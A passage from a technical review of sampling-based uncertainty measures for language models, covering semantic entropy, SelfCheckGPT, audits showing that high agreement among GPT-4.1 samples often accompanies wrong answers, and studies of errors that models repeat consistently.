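1. The software draws ten samples at temperature 1.
2. It takes the samples one at a time and compares each with the first member of every existing group. Two answers have the same meaning if each entails the other, so that neither could be true without the other. A language model makes this judgement with the question in view, since "Paris" on its own asserts nothing.
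3. A sample that matches a group joins it, and a sample that matches none starts a new group.
4. The software computes the entropy from each group's share of the samples.

Entailment is a better test of whether two answers mean the same thing than similar wording. When asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model may answer KRAS G12C in some samples, which is right, and KRAS G12D in others, which is wrong. These answers differ by only one letter, but neither entails the other. The entailment must run both ways, because "1 October 1998" entails "1998" but not the reverse.

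Suppose the ten samples in the earlier bridge example are all worded differently. Grouped by meaning, they give:

| Meaning | Samples | Share p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| B | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| C | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.80 |

The semantic entropy is 0.80 nats. If the software counted each wording as a separate answer, the entropy would be ln 10, or 2.30 nats, the same as if the model had given ten different years. The software compares each sample only with the first member of each group, so it needs between 11 and 23 comparisons here, depending on the order of the samples, instead of comparing all 45 possible pairs.

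The shares in this table come from counting the answers in each group. Farquhar and colleagues' main version adds up the probabilities the model assigned to the texts in each group. They found that counting, which they call discrete semantic entropy, works about as well. It requires only the text of the answers, so developers can use it with models whose probabilities aren't available.

For short, discrete answers, grouping by meaning adds little to counting. Arana and colleagues report that the entropy of extracted answers detected errors about as well as semantic entropy. However, they computed semantic entropy by putting answers in a common format and grouping exact matches, which made the two measures practically identical. Their result therefore isn't evidence that counting would suffice for whole sentences.

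### The original detection results

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on OPT, an open model with 30 billion parameters, using about 8,000 trivia questions. The model's ten samples had 3.89 different meanings on average when its answer was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, and counting the meanings did nearly as well, at 0.79. When the model could read a passage containing the answer, semantic entropy scored 0.77 and counting the meanings scored 0.66.

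Farquhar and colleagues used six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families and five sets of questions. They withheld the passages that came with some of the questions, because the models otherwise made too few mistakes to study. The table gives the average AUROC over the 30 combinations.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.698 |
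| Entropy that ignores meaning | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal states | 0.687 |

The answer marked as right or wrong was drawn separately from the ten samples, at temperature 0.1, as an estimate of the model's best attempt. High entropy therefore indicated that the question was likely to produce errors, but didn't identify which of the ten samples were wrong.

They designed the method to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sampled answer to the next. They state that it does not help with errors a model makes consistently, for instance because its training data contained a common misconception. All these models date from 2022 and 2023, so the figures may not hold for current models.

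### Checking long answers claim by claim

Ten biographies that a model writes of the same person will differ in almost every sentence, even if the model has accurate information about the person's life, because each one selects and orders the facts differently. Comparing whole texts would show spread everywhere, so researchers check smaller pieces.

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) scores an answer one sentence at a time. The model writes a main answer at temperature 0 and 20 more at temperature 1. For each sentence in the main answer, a language model checks whether each of the 20 texts supports it. "Yes" scores 0, "no" scores 1, and the sentence's score is the average. If 15 texts support the sentence and five don't, it scores 0.25.

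Researchers tested SelfCheckGPT on 238 Wikipedia-style passages written by GPT-3, mostly about individual people. Human annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The researchers measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the percentage of flagged sentences that contain errors, averaged over all thresholds. Random flagging would score 73. SelfCheckGPT scored 93.4, and the best measure based on GPT-3's own token probabilities scored 87.5. On the harder task of finding completely invented sentences in passages that were not entirely invented, SelfCheckGPT scored 53 and random flagging would score 30, so false alarms were common.

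One likely cause of false alarms is that a text can fail to support a sentence without contradicting it. If only one of the 20 texts mentions a person's second job, a true sentence about that job scores 0.95. Another version of SelfCheckGPT ignores the "neutral" verdict and weighs only entailment against contradiction. It scored almost as well on the easier task (92.5) but worse on the harder one (45).

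Farquhar and colleagues instead ask the model about each claim directly. In their test on short biographies by GPT-4, a language model split each text into factual claims and, for each claim, wrote six questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 answered every question three times. For each question, the software computed the semantic entropy of the three answers together with the original claim, then averaged the six results to score the claim. Each claim required 18 new answers, or about 130 for a typical biography of seven claims.

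The 21 biographies contained 150 claims, of which 45 were false. Semantic entropy separated true from false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. Most of the method's errors came from questions that did not address the main point of the claim. If a model answers "unknown" every time, its answers agree perfectly and the entropy is 0, so the researchers set the entropy to its maximum whenever more than half of the answers were refusals of this kind.

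*SelfCheck-Eval*, a later system, includes a module that doesn't use entailment. It counts how often each word in the answer, or a word with a very similar meaning, occurs across the samples, and treats rare words as warning signs. A similar word count in SelfCheckGPT scored 85.6 on the easier task. Counting words takes little compute, but it doesn't distinguish "Smith sued Jones" from "Jones sued Smith".

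### What a few samples can establish

Suppose all ten samples give the same year for the bridge. The agreement share is 1 and the entropy is 0, but the model might still give another year on the next draw. If each draw has a chance q of producing a different answer, ten draws will all agree with probability (1 − q)¹⁰. This equals 5% when q is 0.26. Ten agreeing samples therefore leave up to a 26% chance of another answer per draw, at the usual 95% confidence level. With more samples, the bound falls slowly:

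| Samples, all in agreement | Highest plausible chance of another answer per draw |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 40 | 7% |
| 100 | 3% |

Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 samples. The bound applies only to what the model would answer if asked again, not to whether the answer is right.

When the samples disagree, ten may not be enough to show which answer the model gives most often. If the model answers A 60% of the time and B 40%, B will appear more often than A in 17% of sets of ten and tie with A in another 20%.

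Small sets of samples also tend to understate entropy, because they miss rare answers. Suppose the model's true shares for the bridge are 0.7 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.1 for C. Ten samples will miss C 35% of the time, and the average entropy over many sets of ten will be 0.69 nats instead of 0.80. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) confirmed with five open models that counts from about ten samples underestimate the semantic entropy measured from 100.

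McCabe and colleagues borrow a method from ecologists, who estimate how many species a survey missed from the number it recorded only once. In the bridge example, one of the ten samples has a meaning that no other sample shares, so the estimated chance that the next sample brings a new meaning is about one in ten. The Chao–Shen formula, an established correction based on this estimate, raises the entropy from 0.80 to 1.00 nats. McCabe and colleagues' own version also uses the strength of entailment between the answers. It came closer to the 100-sample value than simple counting did for all 20 combinations of model and question set, and on biomedical questions it cut the mean squared error by more than half. The ecologists' estimate doesn't help when all ten samples agree, because no meaning appears just once. The estimated chance of a new meaning is then zero, and the formula leaves the entropy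 at 0.

With five samples, the scores are also very coarse. Arana and colleagues point out that the samples can split in only a few ways, such as four against one or three against two. The lowest entropy above 0 is 0.50 nats, for four against one. They consider such coarse scores sufficient for structured tasks, where they think most of the information is in whether all the samples agree.

A small number of samples works well in some experiments. When Manakul and colleagues used four samples instead of 20, the correlation between their scores and human ratings of whole passages fell only from 0.78 to 0.76. But that correlation measures how well the scores rank 238 passages, so errors in single scores largely average out. If an assistant tells a user that seven of ten samples agree, that number is for one question, and no averaging reduces its sampling error.

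### Temperature and the grouping model

If a single token decides the year in the bridge example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces the entropy from 0.80 to 0.35 nats. Readers therefore need to know the temperature to interpret an entropy.

Researchers have not settled on a sampling temperature. Kuhn and colleagues got the best AUROC on trivia questions at 0.5, because higher temperatures made the answers less accurate and lower ones made them less varied. Farquhar and colleagues used 1 and did not find their method particularly sensitive to the details of sampling. Arana and colleagues used 0.7. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Consistency*, kept each model's default because they found no consensus on the best setting.

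The result also depends on the model that groups the answers. Kuhn and colleagues checked theirs against 300 hand-labelled examples and found it right 92.7% of the time on trivia questions and 95.5% on questions about a passage. Whether two answers mean the same thing is sometimes unclear. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in two others. The grouping model treated these as different meanings, which gives the three samples an entropy of 0.64 nats. Most users would consider them the same answer, which would make the entropy 0.

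A looser rule creates a different problem, because the entropy can then depend on the order of the samples. For the biographies, Farquhar and colleagues grouped two answers if either entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. Suppose the samples are "1998", "1 October 1998" and "3 March 1998", in that order. Both full dates match "1998", the first member of the group, so all three form one group and the entropy is 0. If "1998" comes last, the two full dates conflict and form separate groups, and the entropy is 0.64.

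### Do the scores match what people consider consistent?

Wu and colleagues compared automatic scores with the judgements of 2,976 people in the United States. Three small open models wrote ten answers to each of 100 prompts. Half the prompts were questions about a short story, and half were real messages people sent to chatbots. Participants rated how similar pairs of answers were in meaning on a six-point scale, and the researchers averaged the ratings to get a consistency score for each prompt.

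The best existing automatic measure, which converts each answer into a list of numbers and compares the lists, had a correlation of 0.81 with the human score. Semantic entropy matched the ratings less well. Agreement was also weaker on the real messages, which are closer to what assistants receive. For pairs of answers from Llama 3.2, the best measure's correlation with human ratings was 0.91 on the story questions but 0.70 on the real messages.

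Wu and colleagues conclude that researchers should use human ratings more often. Their own ratings are limited, though, because each participant saw five pairs of answers, each pair from a different prompt, and nobody saw ten answers to one prompt together. A display of spread would show users a whole set, and people might rate a set differently from the average of their ratings of its pairs.

### The criticism that these methods only cluster

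All these methods compare a model's answers with one another. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that they are therefore just forms of clustering, which sorts items into groups by similarity without knowing the right grouping. Semantic entropy sorts answers explicitly. Other methods link the answers in a network by similarity and estimate how many groups it contains. Neither procedure checks whether the answers are true. If a model gives the same false year in all ten samples, its entropy is 0, the same as if it had given the true year each time.

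The paper also shows that the methods disagree about which questions are uncertain. In a test of a Qwen2.5 model on a set of science questions, each method's list held the 10% of questions it rated most uncertain. Of all the questions on either semantic entropy's list or a network method's list, only 13% were on both, so about 24% of each list also appeared on the other, compared with 10% for lists drawn at random. This is a good reason to doubt that any one score measures "the" uncertainty of a model. The scores could still predict errors, since two imperfect methods can each catch errors that the other misses.

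Chen and colleagues argue that an uncertainty score is useful as a safeguard only if it separates right answers from wrong ones, and that researchers already accept this when they report AUROC. They are answering the objection that uncertainty should describe what a model believes, so that a model with a firm false belief should score as certain. To the objection that AUROC is often high, they reply that easy cases dominate it and can hide the most dangerous errors, which are the ones a model repeats confidently. They would rather measure how many errors a score detects when it wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of right answers.

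Even the labels marking answers as right or wrong can be unreliable. Kuhn and colleagues, for example, counted an answer as right if its word overlap with a reference answer exceeded 0.3 on a standard scale. Chen and colleagues show that changing such a threshold can change which method ranks best.

Their description of the methods is largely accurate, and Farquhar and colleagues had already acknowledged that consistent errors go undetected. But forecasters also measure the spread of a weather ensemble only by comparing its members with one another. They know how far to trust that spread because they have compared it with observed errors over many years. Researchers can do the same for language models wherever they can check the answers.

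An experiment by Manakul and colleagues gives some idea of what an outside source can add. They replaced the 20 samples with the first paragraph of the real Wikipedia article about each person. The score hardly changed on the easier task, from 93.4 to 93.6. It rose from 53 to 65 on the harder task, which was finding invented sentences in partly accurate passages.

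## Does disagreement among samples signal a wrong answer?

Language models are wrong more often when their samples disagree than when they agree, so disagreement is a useful warning. Agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right, especially on hard questions. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in all 50 samples for about half of one set of graduate-level science questions, and 41% of those answers were wrong.

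### Ding's audit

These figures come from an audit that Ding published in July 2026, using data from a graduate computer science course. For an assignment, 53 students drew 50 samples per question at temperature 1 from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, for a total of 265,000 samples on 394 questions. About half the questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The rest came from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. For each set of 50 samples, Ding calculated the agreement share and checked whether the most common answer was right.

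He measured the link between the two with a rank correlation, which uses only the order of the values and is 0 when there is no link. He calculated it separately for six groups of results on each of the two question sets. All twelve correlations were positive, ranging from 0.20 to 0.59.

The same students ran GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 on the same questions, so these two models allow a fair comparison. On GPQA, the larger model agreed with itself more but was no more accurate:

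| GPQA Diamond | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement share | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Most common answer right | 52% | 48% |
| Rank correlation of agreement with being right | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Sets with at least 80% agreement | 62% | 77% |
| Errors among those sets | 36% | 48% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.30 | 0.41 |

The 48% error rate has a 95% confidence interval of 40% to 56%. GPT-4.1 nano had a similar error rate at high agreement (50%), but it reached high agreement on only half of its sets. On AIME, the rank correlation was again lower for GPT-4.1 (0.31) than for mini (0.52).

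Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed Ding's data in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*. On GPQA, GPT-4.1 was unanimous in 227 of its 450 sets of samples, and 59% of those unanimous answers were right. About 40% of its wrong majority answers were unanimous, so no rule based on agreement could have distinguished them from the unanimous right answers. The share of samples that agreed predicted whether the majority answer was right with an AUROC between 0.61 and 0.68 on GPQA, depending on the model, and between 0.74 and 0.85 on AIME.

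*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) suggests why agreement might be a better sign of correctness on AIME than on GPQA. High agreement can be wrong only if most samples give the same wrong answer. If a model's mistakes always split evenly between two wrong answers, neither can have more than half the samples, so any answer that does must be right. If every mistake goes to the same wrong answer, no level of agreement rules it out. A GPQA question has only three wrong options, while mistakes on an AIME problem can scatter over 999 wrong numbers. But even on AIME, in the 20% of GPT-4.1's sample sets with the highest agreement, the most common answer was right only 42% of the time.

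Ding also simulated two uses of agreement. In the first, he stopped drawing samples once they reached a consensus, which took 60% fewer samples than always drawing 50 and did not increase errors. In the second, he passed questions with low agreement from GPT-4.1 mini to the larger GPT-4.1. This gave the right answer at most 36% of the time, compared with 40% for GPT-4.1 mini alone, because GPT-4.1 was no better at the questions it received.

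### A perfect score can have a low correlation

Even a perfectly calibrated score can have a correlation between 0.20 and 0.59, so correlations in that range don't necessarily mean a score is poor. Suppose half of a model's answers have a 90% chance of being right, half have a 60% chance, and the score always shows the correct figure. The model will still get 10% of the first group and 40% of the second wrong, and users can't tell which ones from the score.

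To calculate the correlation, let s be the score, and let y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the score is calibrated, the average of y among all answers with score s is s itself, so the covariance of s and y equals the variance of s. If m is the overall share of right answers, the variance of y is m(1 − m), and the correlation is:

r = √(variance of s / (m(1 − m)))

In the example, both scores are 0.15 from their average of 0.75, so the variance of s is 0.15², or 0.0225. The variance of y is 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.1875. The correlation is the square root of the ratio of these variances, √0.12, or about 0.35. A rank correlation gives the same result here, because s and y each take only two values. The next table repeats the calculation for other pairs of scores and adds the AUROC.

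| Confidence deserved by each half of the answers | Correlation with being right | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 95% and 85% | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| 90% and 60% | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| 100% and 50% | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| 95% and 5% | 0.90 | 0.95 |

All four scores are perfectly calibrated. The correlation and the AUROC are low when the questions are similar in difficulty and high when difficulty varies widely. So a low value of either doesn't show that a score is faulty.

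The calibration curve, which plots the agreement share against the percentage of answers that are right, is a better test. If the share were calibrated, answers with at least 80% agreement would be wrong no more than 20% of the time, but GPT-4.1's were wrong 48% of the time. Correlation can't detect this failure because adding the same amount to every score leaves the correlation unchanged. With about half the answers right, a calibrated score averaging 48% would have a correlation of 0.20 if its values typically lay about 10 percentage points from that average. Adding 41 points to every score would keep that correlation but raise the average to 89%, which was the average of GPT-4.1's agreement shares.

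The expected calibration error also indicates overconfidence. For GPT-4.1 on GPQA it was 0.41, which equals the average agreement share (0.89) minus the share of right answers (0.48). They can be equal only if the agreement share matches or exceeds the share of right answers at practically every level of agreement. Overconfidence is therefore a bigger problem than the weak correlation.

### Where the comparison with weather breaks down

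Weather ensembles face a similar limit, since even a perfect one typically reaches a correlation of only about 0.4 to 0.5 between spread and error. The numerical limits aren't comparable, though, because a temperature forecast can be wrong by a little or a lot, while an answer is either right or wrong. In the standard model, the correlation between a forecast's spread and the size of its error can't exceed 0.80. A calibrated score for answers could in principle reach a correlation of 1 with correctness, if it were 100% for every right answer and 0% for every wrong one.

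A more important difference is that forecasters tune an ensemble until its spread matches the error of its forecasts, while repeated samples come from one unchanged model. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) explains that independent samples with the same prompt and settings are draws from a single fixed distribution. Drawing more samples measures that distribution more precisely, but if the model favours a wrong answer, the majority answer becomes more likely to be wrong.

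Forecasters' test of reliability still applies to sampled answers. If the right answer behaved like one more sample, two samples would agree with each other as often as one sample agrees with the right answer. On GPQA, a single sample from GPT-4.1 was right 47% of the time. On average, 89% of the samples for a question gave the most common answer, so two samples would both give that answer at least 79% of the time (0.89²). The samples therefore disagreed with each other at most 21% of the time but with the right answer 53% of the time. In a weather ensemble, forecasters would call this a severe lack of spread.

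Ding revealed some of the missing variation in another experiment by shuffling the answer options. For each of 48 GPQA questions, he drew 50 samples with the options in their original order and 50 more in each of two random orders. This resembles a small change to a forecast's starting conditions, since the order of the options has no bearing on which one is right. The most common answer had the same content in all three orders for only 35% of the questions with GPT-4.1 mini and 56% with GPT-4.1. Both models chose the last option, D, only about 15% of the time, whatever it contained. Shuffling lowered mini's accuracy from 50% to 29% and GPT-4.1's from 46% to 39%, though 48 questions are too few to be sure of the size of these drops. So some of the agreement among samples on multiple-choice questions comes from the positions of the options, and sampling with a single order can't detect this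 effect.

The wording of the prompt may matter in a similar way. The students wrote their own prompts. Zhang, Tang and colleagues compared pairs of 50-sample sets from GPT-4.1 mini on the same GPQA question, and the most common answer differed in 40% of the pairs. Even when at least 98% of the samples in one set agreed, the other set had a different most common answer 17% of the time. It is unclear from the records how much of this the prompts caused, since other settings may have differed too.

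### How far the audit can be trusted

The students may have shared code, and nobody recorded which versions of the models they used. Ding therefore repeated part of the comparison with the versions dated 14 April 2025, using one fixed prompt and 20 samples for each of 48 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more than mini's did (0.89 against 0.82), and both models were right on 48% of the questions, so the overconfidence doesn't depend on the students' prompts or on an unknown model version. The rank correlations were 0.35 for GPT-4.1 and 0.41 for mini, but with so few questions that difference could easily be due to chance, so it remains unclear whether agreement is a worse guide for the larger model.

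Ding also notes that some GPQA questions are ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct, so a few of the unanimous errors may not be errors. The models are old, and OpenAI did not train them to reason at length before answering. When the students asked GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step, its error rate at high agreement fell from 39% to 28%.

To see whether the problem was limited to OpenAI's models, Ding sampled three Claude models ten times each on 48 GPQA questions. Claude Opus 4.7 reached at least 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers (about 15 of 42) were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, had a 20% error rate at the same level of agreement. These figures are rough because the sample is small, and Ding also could not control the temperature.

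### Results by type of question

On questions that a model usually gets right, high agreement is a much safer sign of a correct answer. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on professional finance exams and on calculations from financial tables. They compared each answer with the model's answers to three altered versions of the question, for example with the options reordered or the text translated into French, so their consistency score mostly reflects the effect of changing the question rather than of repeated sampling. Answers that scored at least 0.8 out of 1 were wrong 5.8% of the time, compared with 34% for the rest.

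The paper emphasises that 60% of all errors had high consistency scores, but so did about 90% of all answers, and even a low error rate in such a large group can account for most of the errors. Checking only the inconsistent answers would find 40% of the errors by checking about 10% of the answers. That would be a good use of limited time, but it would miss most of the errors.

Müller and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about long scientific answers. They collected 685,000 responses from up to 20 open models and found the agreement share well calibrated, even on GPQA. Their method probably explains part of the difference from Ding's result. The models judged each multiple-choice option separately, so the share measured agreement on whether that option was correct. Three of the four options are wrong, so a model whose samples rejected every option would show full agreement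 and be right 75% of the time. Finding out which option to choose, as a user may want to do, is harder.

This can't explain the whole difference, because Müller and colleagues also report good calibration on problems with numerical answers. The long reasoning in those answers may have helped. One of their summary measures is also lenient, because it correlates confidence with accuracy across bands of confidence. Confidence that was 30 points too high in every band would still correlate perfectly with accuracy.

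Arana and colleagues drew five samples per prompt from two GPT-4o models and two Claude 4.5 models. The AUROC of their entropy score ranged from 0.64 to 0.80 across the models. By task, it was 0.68 for school maths problems, 0.66 for multiple-choice questions, and 0.96 for instructions such as writing a sentence about the weather without any digits. The 0.96 is of little relevance to ordinary questions, because the recorded "answer" for these instructions was whether the output obeyed the rule, so the samples could disagree only if at least one of them had broken it. A program that can check the rule can also show the user directly whether the output is correct.

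*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on the same 99 trivia questions. The researchers compared each answer with three further samples, and the resulting agreement score had an AUROC of 0.77 for DeepSeek and 0.79 for Claude. All three samples agreed with four of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers and two of Claude's eight. With so few errors, a single one can noticeably change the result. The automatic scoring had also marked several right answers as wrong before the researchers checked the errors by hand.

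In medicine, how often unanimous answers are wrong depends heavily on how hard the questions are. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, drew eight samples per question, mainly from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, all eight samples agreed on 59% of the questions, and 13.4% of those unanimous answers were wrong. On an expert-level set where the model did little better than guessing, 79% of unanimous answers were wrong. A user who saw "8 out of 8" could not tell from that which error rate applied.

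Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, tested 34 models on 200 radiology questions and converted the spread of repeated samples into a confidence score from 0 to 100. When the models had no reference material, the score averaged 94.9 for right answers and 87.8 for errors that a radiologist had marked as likely to cause meaningful harm, delay or mismanagement. These averages don't show how well the score separates the two groups. But 12.0% of all answers were harmful errors, and 8.0% were harmful errors with a score of at least 80. Warning users only when the score was below 80 would therefore have missed two thirds of the harmful errors.

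### Agreement compared with stated confidence

Measuring agreement requires sampling several answers, whereas a model can state its confidence along with a single one. The extra sampling is therefore worthwhile only if agreement adds information beyond stated confidence. In Ding's comparison on 50 GPQA questions, the rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement and 0.21 for stated confidence, but the margins of error were too wide to show which was the better predictor.

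*Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger comparison, with 910 to about 12,000 questions per set. The table shows the AUROC for three of its models. In each cell, the first figure is for agreement among ten samples and the second for stated confidence.

| Questions | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Qwen3.5 (397B) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many subjects, multiple choice (MMLU-Pro) | 0.73 / 0.81 | 0.79 / 0.81 | 0.75 / 0.85 |
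| Graduate-level subjects (SuperGPQA) | 0.66 / 0.66 | 0.70 / 0.67 | 0.69 / 0.70 |
| Difficult reasoning puzzles (BBEH) | 0.73 / 0.75 | 0.77 / 0.71 | 0.60 / 0.67 |
| Olympiad problems (OlympiadBench) | 0.91 / 0.88 | 0.92 / 0.83 | 0.87 / 0.90 |

Whether stated confidence or agreement is the better signal depends on the model. Stated confidence did better on all four sets for Claude, while agreement did better on three of the four for Qwen. Claude's stated confidence was also better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.03 to 0.08, compared with 0.09 to 0.24 for its agreement share. For Qwen, agreement was about as well calibrated as stated confidence on two sets and much better calibrated on the other two.

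These results also suggest that high agreement still overstates how likely an answer is to be right in models newer than GPT-4.1, though by less than in Ding's audit. Across the four sets, only 87% of the tenth of answers with the highest agreement were right, compared with 90% of the tenth with the highest stated confidence. On the graduate-level questions, the calibration error of the agreement share was between 0.21 and 0.24 for every model tested.

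On trivia, Meyer and colleagues found that stated confidence signaled wrong answers far better than agreement among samples, with an AUROC of 0.96 for DeepSeek and 0.94 for Claude. Part of the gap may come from using only three extra samples, which allow just four possible agreement scores. The result seems to conflict with Zhang, Zhu and colleagues' remark that voting among samples is still the stronger signal for short factual questions. Meyer and colleagues found no reliable improvement from averaging stated confidence and agreement.

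Stated confidence also has serious weaknesses. In Müller and colleagues' tests, it was unrelated to accuracy in models trained to follow instructions, and only slightly related in some reasoning models. It also depends on how the user asks. When Meyer and colleagues reworded the question about confidence without changing its meaning, the stated confidence for between 4% and 9% of answers crossed an 80% threshold, although the answers stayed the same. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports that in 14 of 16 tests on reasoning models, stated confidence was more closely linked to whether the model later stood by its answer or abstained than to whether the answer was right.

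Newer models don't consistently state their confidence more accurately. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the worst calibrated model in its comparison, behind models from the previous Gemini generation. According to *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), all eight models tested on questions with images were overconfident on average. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy ranged from about 10 points for Claude Sonnet 5 to almost 60 points for the most overconfident model.

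None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. The most recent results on agreement are for Claude Sonnet 5, tested on 99 trivia questions, and GPT-5.5, tested mostly with altered prompts instead of repeated samples. Both models answered the great majority of those questions correctly. Ding's most worrying result came from questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong half the time, so a fair test of a newer model would need questions that are equally hard for it.

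## Why does a model repeat the same wrong answer?

A language model repeats a wrong answer when it assigns that answer nearly all of the probability, so sampling rarely produces anything else. A display of spread would then show full agreement and give the user no warning. In the two model families with the best data, such errors make up a larger share of all errors in larger models. Training probably contributes, because a model rewarded for right answers does best by always giving its best guess.

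### Errors that show no spread

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call repeated wrong answers self-consistent errors. For each question, they took the model's answer at temperature 0 and drew 15 more samples at temperature 0.5. They counted a wrong answer as a self-consistent error if all 15 samples had the same meaning, and as an inconsistent error if any sample differed. The number of self-consistent errors fell steeply over the first few samples but levelled off after about ten, so drawing many more samples would probably not have removed most of them.

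When asked for the lightest of the widely used structural metals, the model always answered aluminium instead of magnesium. Tan and colleagues found blogs and articles that make the same mistake, which may have been in the training data. When asked which moon appears when the Earth is between the moon and the sun, the model always answered a new moon instead of a full moon, two terms that people also confuse. These are individual cases, and confirming the cause would require the full training data.

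The table gives the number of errors on a large set of trivia questions. Model sizes are in billions of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

| Model | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 1,124 | 23,560 | 5% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 2,884 | 23,838 | 11% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 4,831 | 17,835 | 21% |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 3,819 | 8,165 | 32% |
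| Qwen2.5, 3B | 2,303 | 31,076 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 6,531 | 27,987 | 19% |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 4,837 | 18,475 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 5,100 | 17,963 | 22% |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 4,824 | 11,796 | 29% |

From the 8B to the 70B Llama model, self-consistent errors fell by a fifth, while inconsistent errors fell by more than half. Larger models therefore make fewer errors overall, but sampling can reveal a smaller share of those that remain. Tan and colleagues conclude that self-consistent errors stay stable or increase as models grow, which is a little too pessimistic for these figures.

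On science questions, semantic entropy separated Llama 3.1 8B's inconsistent errors from its right answers with an AUROC of 0.88. For self-consistent errors, the AUROC was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. This low score is almost entirely due to how self-consistent errors are defined. Their samples all agree, so their entropy is about as low as possible, and right answers can only match or exceed it. For example, if entropy is 0 for every self-consistent error and for 92% of right answers, and each tie counts as half, the AUROC is 0.46.

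Methods that don't use agreement also did worse on self-consistent errors. Asking the model whether its own answer was true gave an AUROC of 0.76 for inconsistent errors and 0.63 for self-consistent ones. A classifier trained on the model's internal states fell from 0.92 to 0.79. The internal states therefore contain some information about self-consistent errors, but less than about inconsistent ones.

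Consistency between a model's answers and its own checks can mislead in a similar way. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* tested whether ten leading models apply a concept the same way when they write something and when they later grade it. In a clinical test, the more consistent models were more vulnerable to mistakes that physicians had confirmed.

### Would another model make the same mistake?

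Tan and colleagues took the wrong answers that Qwen2.5 7B gave every time and checked how often other models also gave them every time. The largest overlap was 28.7%, with Qwen2.5 14B on science questions. On trivia the overlap ranged from 5.4% to 14.2%.

A detector built on this finding passes the question and the first model's answer through a second model. A small classifier estimates from the second model's internal states whether the answer is wrong, and the detector combines this estimate with one from the first model's own internal states. Adding Qwen2.5 14B as the second model raised the AUROC for detecting Llama 3.1 8B's self-consistent errors on science questions from 0.79 to 0.87. The detector needs no extra samples, but developers must be able to read the internal states of both models.

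The overlap figures understate how often models share mistakes, because they would not count a second model that gave the same wrong answer in 14 of 15 samples. Studies that look only at questions several models get wrong find much more agreement. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models share more of their errors than less accurate ones.

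An older test had similar results. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 multiple-choice questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. If the models had picked wrong options at random, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. The actual share ranged from about 23% to 100% across the questions.

These findings are compatible with the low overlap because they use different denominators. Suppose model X repeats a wrong answer on each of 100 questions. Model Y answers 70 of them correctly, gives X's wrong answer to 24, and gives some other wrong answer to 6. The overlap is only 24% of all the questions, but the models agree on 80% of the 30 questions they both get wrong. In this example, a second model is useful mainly because it often answers correctly, and much less because it makes different mistakes.

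### A stable preference for the wrong answer

Independent samples can agree on a wrong answer. If each sample has a 95% chance of giving the same wrong year, ten samples will all give that year about 60% of the time.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues tested whether such preferences are enough to explain the wrong majorities in real data. For each set of samples with a wrong majority, they estimated the model's preferences on that question from other sets, then simulated independent draws from those preferences. For five open models, the simulations reproduced nearly all of the observed agreement. For Ding's GPT-4.1 data, they reproduced 81% to 93% of it on the GPQA science questions but only 59% to 78% on the AIME maths problems. The rest could come from differences between the students' set-ups, which would make samples within one set more alike than samples from different sets. The researchers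 didn't establish where the preferences come from.

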